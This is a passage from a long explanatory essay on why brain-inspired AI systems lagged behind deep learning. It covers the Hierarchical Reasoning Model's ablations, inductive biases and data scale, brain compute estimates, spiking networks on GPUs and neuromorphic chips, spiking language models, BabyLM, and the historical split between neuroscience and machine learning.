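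The design did not become a general vision system. Vicarious turned to industrial robots, and Alphabet bought it in 2022. Its robotics business went to Intrinsic, an Alphabet company, and George and other researchers joined DeepMind. The sale is weak evidence about the design, and no published test compared the network with deep learning on large collections of varied photographs. The network's assumptions suited letters, which are mostly outline. Sutton's argument implies that they would help less with photographs of fur, water or crowds, but this remains a prediction.

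### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A more recent brain-inspired design received the kind of controlled testing that the older ones lacked. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, presented a network (HRM) with two modules, inspired by the way different areas of the cortex work at different speeds. A fast module L handles details, and a slow module H is meant to plan:

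z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), several times per cycle
z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once per cycle

Here x is the puzzle, and z_L and z_H are the modules' internal states. HRM is only loosely biologically grounded. Both modules are transformers trained by gradients, and Wang and colleagues say the modules do not map directly onto particular brain rhythms.

With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. The HRM paper lists 34.5% for o3-mini-high, a far larger language model from OpenAI. ARC Prize, which runs the test, then checked HRM's performance. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 32% on hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

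ARC Prize also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces part of a system to see how much it contributes. The team replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the training unchanged. The transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the difference.

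Most of the gain came from an outer loop that feeds the model's state back in so that it can revise its answer. One round of revision raised accuracy by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the accuracy of a single pass.

Three other teams tested the hierarchy in different ways. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in a critique also titled *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, removed the slow module. Poggio co-invented HMAX, so he was open to ideas from the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the hierarchy and the biological argument to build the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, compared one shared module with two separate modules of the same total size.

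| Comparison | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM's two modules or an ordinary transformer of equal size | ARC-AGI-1 | Transformer within about 5 points | ARC Prize |
| HRM's two four-layer modules or one eight-layer module | Sudoku | Similar accuracy | Ge and colleagues |
| TRM with separate networks or one shared network | Sudoku | 82.4% separate, 87.4% shared | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
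| Separate or shared modules with equal parameters | Five kinds of puzzle | Neither consistently better | Shakhvalieva and colleagues |

Recurrence, another feature that Wang's team took from the brain, did matter to HRM's success on some tasks, although the hierarchy was not the source of that success. Shakhvalieva and colleagues found that a network without recurrence solved 18.3% of Sudoku puzzles and 8% of mazes, compared with 50% and 71.1% for HRM. On ARC-AGI-1, with one attempt per puzzle, the scores were much closer, at 30.75% without recurrence and 32% for HRM. In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) added a further level to the nested updates, but with their small computing budget almost no model solved any puzzles, so the test was inconclusive.

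Another brain-inspired choice may have hurt accuracy. HRM sends errors back only through the last update of each module, which Wang's team considered more plausible for a brain than storing the whole sequence. When Jolicoeur-Martineau put the same shortcut into TRM, its Sudoku accuracy fell from 87.4% to 56.5%. HRM can still do well with the shortcut, as Ge and colleagues raised its Sudoku accuracy from 55% to above 90% by letting it stop when it predicted that its answer was right.

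HRM's small training set also makes it look more general than it is. When the model answers, it gets an identifier for the puzzle rather than the puzzle's example pairs. It learned what the identifier means by training on those pairs, so it can't attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training. TRM works the same way, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM's score dropped to zero when the identifier was blank or random.

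Shakhvalieva and colleagues have since reached 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 with a 13.6-million-parameter model that has no separate planning module. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5% for the general-purpose language model of that name. The test sets and computing budgets differ, but large general models now clearly lead on a test where HRM had briefly beaten some of them.

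### Which structure helps, and with how much data

Deep learning also contains plenty of human design, including convolution and attention, the selecting step in a transformer. Both are inductive biases, assumptions built into a learner that make some solutions easier to find than others. Convolution assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a feature useful in one place will be useful everywhere. Attention assumes much less, since any part of the input can influence any other and the network learns which parts should influence which.

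How much such an assumption helps depends on the amount of data. Convolution was useful with ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Bartunov and colleagues' backpropagation networks did about 8 percentage points worse there without shared weights, though the networks without them were also narrower. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a transformer that cuts an image into patches and has very few built-in assumptions about images. It did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but matched or beat them after training on up to 300 million images. For this task, at least, the benefit of convolution faded somewhere between one million and a few hundred million images.

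Animals have nothing like 300 million labelled pictures. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this point in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), where he argued that most animal behaviour depends on structure set by the genome and not on clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Zador does not claim that the genome lists every connection, because it is far too small:

human genome: 3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits
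wiring list: 10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes 37 bits. A full list of the brain's connections would need about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, so the genome must contain compact rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it favours rules general enough to help with new situations. He proposes that AI researchers look for such rules in the wiring of animal brains.

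Zador's argument gives good reason to think that learning from little data requires built-in structure, but it doesn't show that people can design that structure. Evolution found the rules for building it by testing an enormous number of animals over hundreds of millions of years, which is closer to Sutton's search and learning than to a team deciding what a model of the hippocampus should do. A pre-trained language model also starts each new task with a great deal of structure, but it learned that structure from data.

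*Using Neuroscience to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (Ullman, 2019) describes a kind of innate structure that avoids the main weakness of hand-built modules. A model of infant vision that Ullman helped develop starts with no concept of a hand, but is sensitive to a particular pattern of motion. This pattern reliably picks out hands in a moving scene, which gives the model training examples without a human teacher. Once the model can recognise hands, they help it learn which way people are looking. Because the built-in part is tiny and serves to guide learning, the model can keep improving as it sees more.

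The designers of Spaun and the Recursive Cortical Network mostly built in finished functions rather than starting points for learning. This let their systems work with little data but limited how much more data could improve them. Good starting points are also hard to find. Ullman suggests copying them from the brain or having a computer search for them, and describes the problem of learning innate structures as poorly understood.

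## Computing power, data and hardware

A network with little built-in structure has to learn that structure from data, which takes many examples and the computing power to process them. The third proposed explanation for the gap is that brain-based systems never had enough data or computing power. If that is right, their designs may have been sound, and training them at the scale of a modern language model would make them about as capable.

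### AlexNet

Deep learning is itself the best evidence that scale can make an old idea succeed. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, that year's ImageNet winner. It had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with 650,000 units and 60 million parameters. The team trained it with about 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs, which took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards sold for video games. The team's competition entry, which averaged several such networks, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

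Le Cun's 1989 digit-recognition network already combined convolution with backpropagation, and it took three days to train. Krizhevsky's team later trained a network with about 23,000 times as many free parameters on more than 100 times as many images in roughly twice that time.

Krizhevsky and colleagues also used some newer techniques. Each unit output max(0, a), where a is its total input. Its slope was therefore 1 whenever it was active, so errors did not shrink as they passed back through it. In a small test, a network of these units learned six times faster than one whose units had the older S-shaped response. The team switched off random units during training, which stopped the large network from memorising the photographs. But they expected further gains from faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone.

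The computation involved is easy to estimate. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. AlexNet needs about 1.4 × 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, and training on that picture costs about three times as much because of the backward sweep:

3 × 1.4 × 10⁹ FLOP × 1.2 × 10⁶ pictures × 90 passes ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Brain modellers could buy the same graphics cards as deep learning researchers, and some had far more computing power. The K computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. At full speed, it could have trained AlexNet about 50 times in those 40 minutes. A shortage of machines therefore can't explain why brain-based systems were already behind in 2012, which leaves the question of why they gained so little from the machines that existed.

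### Why GPUs suit spikes badly

Biologically grounded architectures fell behind partly because GPUs are built for dense matrix multiplication, in which every unit in one layer sends a number to every unit in the next. Suppose two layers have 1,000 units each, joined by a million weights. An ordinary network does a million multiplications and additions per example. A spiking network in which 5% of the units fire at each time step uses only 50,000 of the weights per step. Because a spike is either present or absent, the network can add those weights without multiplying. Over five time steps, it needs 250,000 additions.

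Sparse activity is hard to exploit on a GPU, which works fastest when it processes many examples together, because each example activates different units. If each unit is active for 5% of examples, the chance that a given unit is silent for all 100 examples in a batch is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the GPU still has to fetch nearly every weight from memory.

A second problem is that spiking neurons are hard to train in parallel. During training, a transformer can process every word of a passage at once because the whole text is already available. A spiking neuron's voltage at step 100 depends on its voltage at step 99, so the GPU has to work through the steps in order, with much of its capacity idle. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) write in *SpikingBrain2.0* that conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training for these reasons, and add that spikes carry too little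 precision for stable learning.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says a research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Most of its algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but it took decades to become widely accepted. Ordinary processors of the time executed instructions one at a time and had limited memory bandwidth, which made large matrix multiplications very slow. Most specialised AI machines were designed for logic programming.

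GPUs were designed for graphics, but they happened to supply the computing power that deep learning had lacked. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker suspects that newer ideas are now also losing out because they don't suit the available hardware. Capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks for vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips. Developing a new chip typically takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million, so few companies will build one for an idea that has no customers yet.

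Hardware could also have held back brain-based AI, but Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. One partial test is to compare the accuracy of two methods on the same network after the same number of training examples, ignoring how long each takes. Faster hardware shortens training without changing what a network learns from a given set of examples. A method that matches backpropagation's accuracy but takes much longer could therefore be limited by its hardware. If the method is also much less accurate, faster hardware will help only if accuracy keeps rising with more training.

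On ImageNet, equilibrium propagation came close to backpropagation's accuracy but took 12 times as long. A physical circuit that settles to equilibrium by itself might remove most of the extra time. Feedback alignment misclassified more than 90% of the images, and a faster chip would not have improved its accuracy.

This test misses an indirect effect. A method that takes 12 times as long gets fewer experiments and much less tuning for the same money. Poorly suited hardware may therefore have lowered the accuracy of brain-plausible rules as well as their speed.

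### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips are the other way to test for a hardware lottery, because engineers design them to suit spikes. They place memory next to many small processors, which exchange spikes and do little work when none arrive. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from the SyNAPSE programme, appeared in 2014. It had a million neurons and 256 million synapses and used about 70 milliwatts. Networks could not learn on the chip, so users had to train them on other machines. In 2016, an IBM team led by Steven Esser trained convolutional networks with a form of backpropagation and ran them on TrueNorth. They processed more than 1,000 images a second, with accuracy close to the best of the time on several tests.

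Loihi 2, a later chip from Intel, can change its synapses while running, using local learning rules. In 2024, Intel combined 1,152 of these chips in Hala Point, a machine with 1.15 billion neurons that draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel reported an efficiency of 15 trillion operations per second per watt, which it said rivalled or exceeded that of GPUs. According to a footnote, the test network had 14,784 layers and received random noise as input, so the test measured the energy efficiency of the machine's arithmetic without giving the network anything to recognise.

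TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) describes a machine with 35,000 SpiNNaker2 chips, developed within the Human Brain Project, and over five million processor cores. Sandia Lab News reports that these chips are 18 times as efficient as GPUs, but such figures depend heavily on the task and on the GPU used for comparison.

Tests on useful tasks also show energy savings. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes a language model that avoids matrix multiplication. When generating text, the model ran three times faster on Loihi 2 than on an H100, a leading Nvidia GPU, and used at least 14 times less energy per token (a word or piece of a word). The H100 was faster at processing the prompt. In *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025), Loihi 2 removed noise from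 live audio with at least three times less energy than a small Nvidia computer. But the Nvidia computer used 32-bit numbers while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights, so better software might have narrowed the gap.

Energy claims based on calculation deserve more suspicion, because many leave out the energy used to move data. *STEP* (2025) estimates that a multiplication followed by an addition takes 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an addition alone takes 0.9 picojoules, which favours spiking networks. But fetching a single bit from a nearby memory takes 3.12 picojoules, so fetching an 8-bit weight takes about 25, far more than either operation. *STEP* reports that, with memory included, a spiking transformer used more energy than an ordinary transformer with low-precision numbers.

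*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024) calculates when spikes save energy. A neuron that can fire in any of five time steps has six possible spike counts, from 0 to 5, so the fair comparison is with a unit that outputs a 3-bit number. On typical neuromorphic hardware, the spiking version uses less energy only if neurons fire in fewer than 5.7% of the time steps.

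None of these results suggests that a neuromorphic chip makes a network more capable. The language model on Loihi 2 was the same model that ran on the H100. A stronger test of the hardware lottery would be to train a large spiking network from scratch on neuromorphic hardware and compare it with a deep network trained on GPUs for the same money. Nobody has published such a test at the scale of a modern language model.

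### Spiking language models

Spiking language models seem to come closer to meeting that test, and the best hold fluent conversations. But their developers usually start from a language model that someone else has trained.

Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, began with Qwen2.5-7B, an open transformer from the Chinese company Alibaba that had learned from 18 trillion tokens. They replaced its attention layers with cheaper versions and trained the result on another 150 billion tokens. Then they replaced the numbers passing between units with spike counts. If a unit's activity is 2.3 and its firing threshold is 0.8, it sends three spikes:

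2.3 / 0.8 = 2.875, which rounds to 3

The receiving unit adds the connection's weight three times instead of multiplying it by 2.3. The threshold adjusts to the unit's typical activity. To make the neuron work well on GPUs, the team removed the gradual leak of voltage and calculated the whole spike count in one step. The spikes occur one after another only if the model later runs on a suitable chip.

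On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, the converted 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.8%, compared with 74.2% for the original. The team had not yet added spikes, so the loss came from the new attention layers and the retraining. In a separate evaluation, adding spikes and 8-bit weights lowered the MMLU score by another two points. A larger version with 76 billion parameters scored 73.6%, close to the 75.3% that the original scored under the same test conditions.

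SpikingBrain started answering a million-token prompt 26.5 times sooner than the original model because its attention layers need less computation on long texts, not because it uses spikes. The spikes are supposed to save energy. Pan and colleagues calculated that the spikes would cut the energy used for arithmetic by 97.7% compared with 16-bit multiplication and by 85.2% compared with 8-bit. This calculation assumes idealised hardware and leaves out the data movement that reversed the result in *STEP*.

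For SpikingBrain2.0, released in April 2026, the team converted a newer Qwen model using only 14 billion tokens in the main retraining stage. The new model kept more than 95% of the original's average score on general tests. In simulations of a neuromorphic chip, using spikes cut power by 46.5–48.1% compared with ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. This saving is large but well below the earlier calculation, which measured something narrower.

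Other teams use distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the outputs of a trained one. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) describes a spiking model with 1.3 billion parameters that could hold a simple dialogue after distillation on 10 billion tokens and gave more accurate answers after 25 billion. *SpikingMamba* (2025) compares distillation with training from scratch. Its distilled model predicted text from a collection of Wikipedia articles better than two earlier spiking models, although only the earlier models had trained on that collection.

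Spiking language models trained from scratch remain small. *SpikeDecoder* (2026) presents a GPT-style network that communicates entirely by spikes and learns directly from text, but its developers tested it only on small datasets and had to compensate for performance lost as they made each part spiking. Training a spiking model to imitate an existing network doesn't guarantee success either. SpikeBERT, an earlier model trained this way, scored 59.7% on the GLUE collection of language tests, which *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) puts nearly 20% below competitive models.

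An ordinary network did most of the learning in these models, as with the image networks that researchers converted to spikes, so the models provide little evidence of what spiking networks could have learned by themselves.

### How much computation a brain needs

A brain-like system might still need more computing power than anyone has given it. To see how much, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating it. The one he trusted most counts the signals that synapses receive and how much arithmetic it might take to imitate the effect of each:

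10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that it would take more than 10²¹. He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. The most efficient program might also work quite differently from a brain and need less computing power.

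Those are running costs. A rough cost for learning is the computation a brain does while it grows up and gets an education. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the central estimate is:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 (2023) and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4 (2025). According to Epoch AI, training Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time and cost about $490 million, so a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP. The table applies that price to a human lifetime of learning.

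| Estimate for the brain | FLOP per second | FLOP in 30 years | Compared with Grok 4 | Cost at Grok 4's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹³ | 10²² | 1/50,000 | $10,000 |
| Central | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1/500 | $1 million |
| High | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1/5 | $100 million |

On the central estimate, the largest laboratories have had enough computing power for several years, and they can now reach even the high estimate. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025 and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

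The $1 million price is probably too low for a small group. Even at one byte per synapse, storing 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses alone would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes of memory, or 1,250 to 12,500 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Using that many GPUs to fit 30 years of experience into three months would cost about $5 million to $55 million, although the arithmetic would need only about 200 of them at Grok 4's level of efficiency. CerebroSim's memory-saving method would not help, because it works only for random synapses.

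The system would also have to run 120 times faster than a brain. Each moment would depend on the one before, and GPUs do this kind of sequential work badly. Researchers would go through many failed runs before a successful one.

The lifetime figure also leaves out evolution, which supplied the brain's initial structure and learning rules. Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP over evolutionary history, around 200 trillion times as much as Grok 4's training. Researchers could never finish repeating that search, but they can study the brain it produced, and people designed the transformer without repeating it. The lifetime figure is a fair estimate for a team that already has a good brain-like algorithm, but it is little help in estimating the resources needed to find one.

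In 2012, by contrast, AlexNet's two graphics cards would have needed about 30,000 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a shortage of computing power could easily have prevented a brain-like system from reaching human-level ability. But deep learning pulled ahead of brain-based systems with AlexNet, whose entire training used only as much computation as a brain performs in about eight minutes, on the central estimate.

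### How much language a child hears

The brain's advantage is much clearer with data. Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, according to an estimate used by the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition to train language models on small amounts of text. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens. At about three English words for every four tokens, that is more than 13 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many as a 12-year-old has heard.

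Children also see, touch and act. Yann LeCun has argued that their total input is far larger than their vocabulary suggests. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received:

2 × 10⁶ bytes × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

At two bytes per token, Qwen2.5's training text is less than half of that. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak fluently, so vision probably doesn't account for most of the difference in how much language children and the model need.

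BabyLM tests how far researchers can close the gap. As *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains, the competition started in 2023 and limited training data to 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. Its grammar tests include sentence pairs such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", and a model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct one. After the first round, the organisers reported that the best entries had beaten some models trained on trillions of words. That result covered a limited set of tests, and BabyLM models are clearly weaker than frontier models in conversation.

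The winning methods have borrowed little from the brain. In the first round, many teams imitated childhood by training their models on simple language before complex language, but most gained little. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track, judged on language tasks, learned by filling in hidden words and changed which words it hid during training. Other strong entries combined this with next-word prediction. All of these are deep learning methods that use backpropagation.

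The competition has expanded beyond English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) sets up a separate contest in which models start from random weights and learn from about 102 million words. A brain-based system that learned better from little data could enter either one without a large computing budget, so lack of money is a poor explanation for why no such system has won.

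However, BabyLM does not reproduce the ratio of computation to words in human learning. If a person hears 200 million words by the age of 30, the brain performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word, according to the central estimate. Training a 7-billion-parameter transformer takes about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, roughly 100,000 times less. Most of the brain's activity has nothing to do with language, so the real difference is smaller, but the brain probably still does far more computation per word. BabyLM sets no limit on FLOP, though it now allows only ten passes through the text. In the 2024 round, the organisers found that entries that used more computation tended to score higher. No entrant has come near the brain's ratio, so it remains unclear how much of a child's advantage comes from a better learning algorithm and how much from more computation per word.

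## How neuroscience and machine learning became separate research communities

The last of the five proposed explanations for why brain-based systems fell behind is that few people worked on them, and those few had little contact with machine learning, a much larger field whose tests and software could have helped them. The two groups began as one, so their history gives some idea of whether the separation caused the gap in capability or resulted from it.

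### The shared groups of the 1980s

In the early 1980s, psychologists, computer scientists and biologists began meeting at the University of California, San Diego, as the Parallel Distributed Processing group. David Rumelhart and James McClelland led the group, and Geoffrey Hinton was an early member. Francis Crick, who later criticised most neural networks as unrealistic, co-wrote a chapter on the anatomy of the cortex for the group's 1986 book. Members called their approach connectionism and held that thinking arises from many simple units, and that a system's knowledge lies in the connections between them.

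Connectionists used the same methods to build machines and to explain brains. In 1987, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg used backpropagation to train NETtalk, a small network, to read English aloud, and they counted how many sounds it got right. A year later, David Zipser and Richard Andersen used backpropagation to study how monkeys locate objects. If an object appears 10 degrees to the right of where the eyes are pointing, and the eyes are turned 15 degrees to the left, the object is 5 degrees to the left of straight ahead. Zipser and Andersen trained a network to do this calculation, then compared its hidden units with neurons recorded in monkeys' parietal cortex and found that the units responded much like the neurons.

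The conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) first met in Denver in 1987 and included work on both biological and artificial networks. Its founders had planned it as an open meeting the year before, at an invitation-only workshop in Snowbird, Utah. In Brain Inspired's *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel*, the theoretical neuroscientist Alexandre Pouget describes himself as part of a generation that "grew up" at NIPS and says its members have argued for 30 years about which field contributes to the other.

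### The turn to statistics

During the 1990s, machine learning researchers lost interest in neural networks of every kind. Many moved to statistical methods such as the support vector machine, which Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik introduced in 1992 at Bell Labs. Boser and Guyon had worked on the laboratory's neural networks for reading digits.

A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. Suppose each example is a single number, with 1 and 2 in one class and 5 and 7 in the other. The boundary goes at 3.5, halfway between 2 and 5, and would stay there if the 7 were 700. Finding the boundary is an optimization problem with a single minimum, so two laboratories with the same data and settings get the same answer. A neural network's result depends on its random starting weights, and researchers could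 prove little about how well it would do on new examples.

The new methods were also just as accurate on the tests of the time. In 1998, Yann LeCun's group reported the same 0.8% error rate on MNIST for its best single convolutional network and for a support vector machine adapted to the task. Patrice Simard and two colleagues at Microsoft later recalled the NIPS organisers pointing out in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

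Brain modellers increasingly met at their own conferences. They had held an annual computational neuroscience meeting since the early 1990s, and in 2004 Pouget, Anthony Zador and others started Cosyne, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), Cosyne is now the largest conference in its field, and 1,366 people attended in Lisbon in 2026. By comparison, NeurIPS, called NIPS until 2018, drew about 13,000 people in 2019.

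This history makes it harder to blame the split for the later gap between biologically grounded AI and deep learning. By 2000, the machine learning community had turned away from the researchers who later built deep learning as well as from the brain modellers.

### Neural data and benchmarks

Machine learning researchers compare methods on benchmarks, shared tests that give each system a single score on the same data. A newcomer can enter without anyone's approval, and a good score is hard to dismiss. Brain modellers mostly judge a model by how well it fits measurements of the brain or behaviour.

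In 2018, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, which rates image networks by how well they predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. The researchers show the same pictures to a network and a monkey. They use some of the pictures to work out which combination of the network's units best predicts each recorded neuron's response, then test the prediction on the rest. Among networks that classified fewer than about 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly, the more accurate ones tended to predict brain activity better. Above that level, the relationship largely disappeared.

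Beyond that point, a researcher has to choose between accuracy and similarity to the brain. If a change to a network raises its accuracy by two points but makes it match the visual cortex slightly less well, an engineer keeps the change and a brain modeller removes it. After a hundred such decisions each, they have very different networks, even if they started with the same one. Spaun's builders made this kind of choice when they counted its human-like memory errors as a success.

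Neuroscientists don't agree on a single measure of progress. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they are divided over large AI models trained to predict brain responses. Some doubt that such models, however accurate, will help explain how the brain works. Without an agreed measure, brain modellers have more trouble proving real progress to others.

### The growth of industrial AI

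The success of AlexNet in 2012 brought large companies into the field. In 2013, Google bought the start-up that Hinton had formed with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and Facebook hired LeCun later that year. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In its review of the literature on this period, *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) describes a common complaint that company laboratories concentrated on large models that need enormous computing facilities, which narrowed AI research towards short-term applications and moved it further from the study of the brain.

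DeepMind was a partial exception. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis had a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and the company employed neuroscientists and published their work. Semafor reports that AI companies are now keen to recruit neuroscientists. It gives the example of Aldo Battista, who studied decision-making at New York University before he joined Meta and said he wanted his work to have an impact on people. Such moves bring knowledge into AI companies but also take people away from academic brain modelling.

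### What citation studies found

Several researchers have tried to measure how far apart the fields are. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) presents a citation analysis by Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra. He concludes that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, such as programs for analysing data, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is long-established concepts. Duarte writes that the actual machinery behind AI's recent achievements owes surprisingly little to neuroscience.

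The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* section followed the analysis with two commentaries that question how much it can show. One argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence on AI, and proposes tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields. Citations could miss some of this influence. A researcher who uses a convolutional network today will cite a recent network, whose designers cited an earlier one, and it may take several more steps to reach the studies of the visual cortex that inspired Fukushima. Hinton and Hassabis both studied the mind before they built AI systems, and reference lists don't record what they learned from it.

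The other commentary cites the rising number of brain-inspired AI papers, which its summary calls a "substantial footprint". That number can rise even while neuroscience's share of AI papers falls. If 50 of 1,000 AI papers draw on neuroscience in one year and 500 of 50,000 do so later, the number grows tenfold while the share falls from 5% to 1%. The share shows how much neuroscience matters to a typical AI researcher. The total is more relevant to the small-community explanation, because 500 papers a year could support a productive field even if most machine learning researchers ignored it.

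Fontaine searched for AI terms in 855,691 papers published in 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2020, each with at least ten references and ten citations. Only 26,374 of them, about 3%, mention an AI term in the title or abstract. He used a language model to convert each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers with similar content got similar lists. He then reduced the lists to points on a flat map, grouped the points into nine clusters of related research, and traced citations between the clusters.

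The map shows AI and neuroscience still growing together, but since the 1990s the growth has been most pronounced in research on neurodegenerative diseases. AI methods developed in one part of neuroscience also tended to stay there. An earlier study by Fontaine and colleagues (2024) found that the spread of AI through neuroscience since 1970 was limited and depended mostly on a specialised group of researchers.

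Fontaine's data exclude conference proceedings, an important gap for a history of the split because the two communities met most often at NIPS. A keyword search also can't distinguish a model of how neurons learn from a program that looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in scans. The study therefore supports Duarte's point about tools better than it measures the exchange of ideas.

The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025) finds that the list reflects a surge in AI research within the field. The *NeuroAI* section of Frontiers in Neuroscience does not accept papers that merely apply standard machine learning to neural data without learning anything about the brain, which suggests that such papers are common.

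### Whether a small community held brain-based AI back

According to the small-community explanation, a field with few researchers produces few shared tools and benchmarks, so each team has to build its own. This slows progress, and students choose a field where results come faster, so the original field stays small.

Such a loop can turn a modest difference into a large one. Suppose two fields start with 100 researchers each. If one grows by 10% a year and the other by 30%, they will have about 260 and 1,380 researchers after ten years. But the loop does not explain why one field grew faster to begin with.

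Brain-based AI shows some signs of the split between neuroscience and machine learning. The 84 cognitive architectures in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey had about 900 applications, or roughly 11 each, and most had their own software. In 2015 Numenta, the company behind HTM, published its own benchmark for spotting anomalies in data streams, and HTM scored highest in the company's tests. That result did little to persuade researchers who worked on images or language.

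The clearest evidence that the size of a research community matters is that equilibrium propagation took nine years to reach ImageNet. A larger community would probably have done the necessary engineering sooner.

But neural networks were also a small and unfashionable field before 2012, and they still succeeded. Early that year, reviewers for a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper on convolutional networks from LeCun's group, although he said it had record accuracy on standard tests. A few months later, three people in Toronto won the ImageNet competition with AlexNet, and by 2014 nearly every entrant used a convolutional network. The field grew because this result had shown that its method worked.

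Brain-based systems were already behind when few people worked on deep learning, so a difference in numbers can't be the main reason the gap opened. It could explain much of why the gap then widened so quickly.

The Human Brain Project had €607 million, far more than deep learning researchers had before 2012. It shows that a large, well-funded community can study the brain for ten years without producing a capable machine. However, the project had different aims, so it was not a fair test of what that money could have done for brain-based AI.

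Isolation is a better explanation than small size, because it could account for why one small field succeeded and another did not. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton were few, but they could use labelled photographs that computer vision researchers had collected for their own purposes. Yet nothing prevented brain modellers from entering the ImageNet competition too. With the learning rules they had, they would probably have done badly, judging by how feedback alignment later performed on ImageNet.

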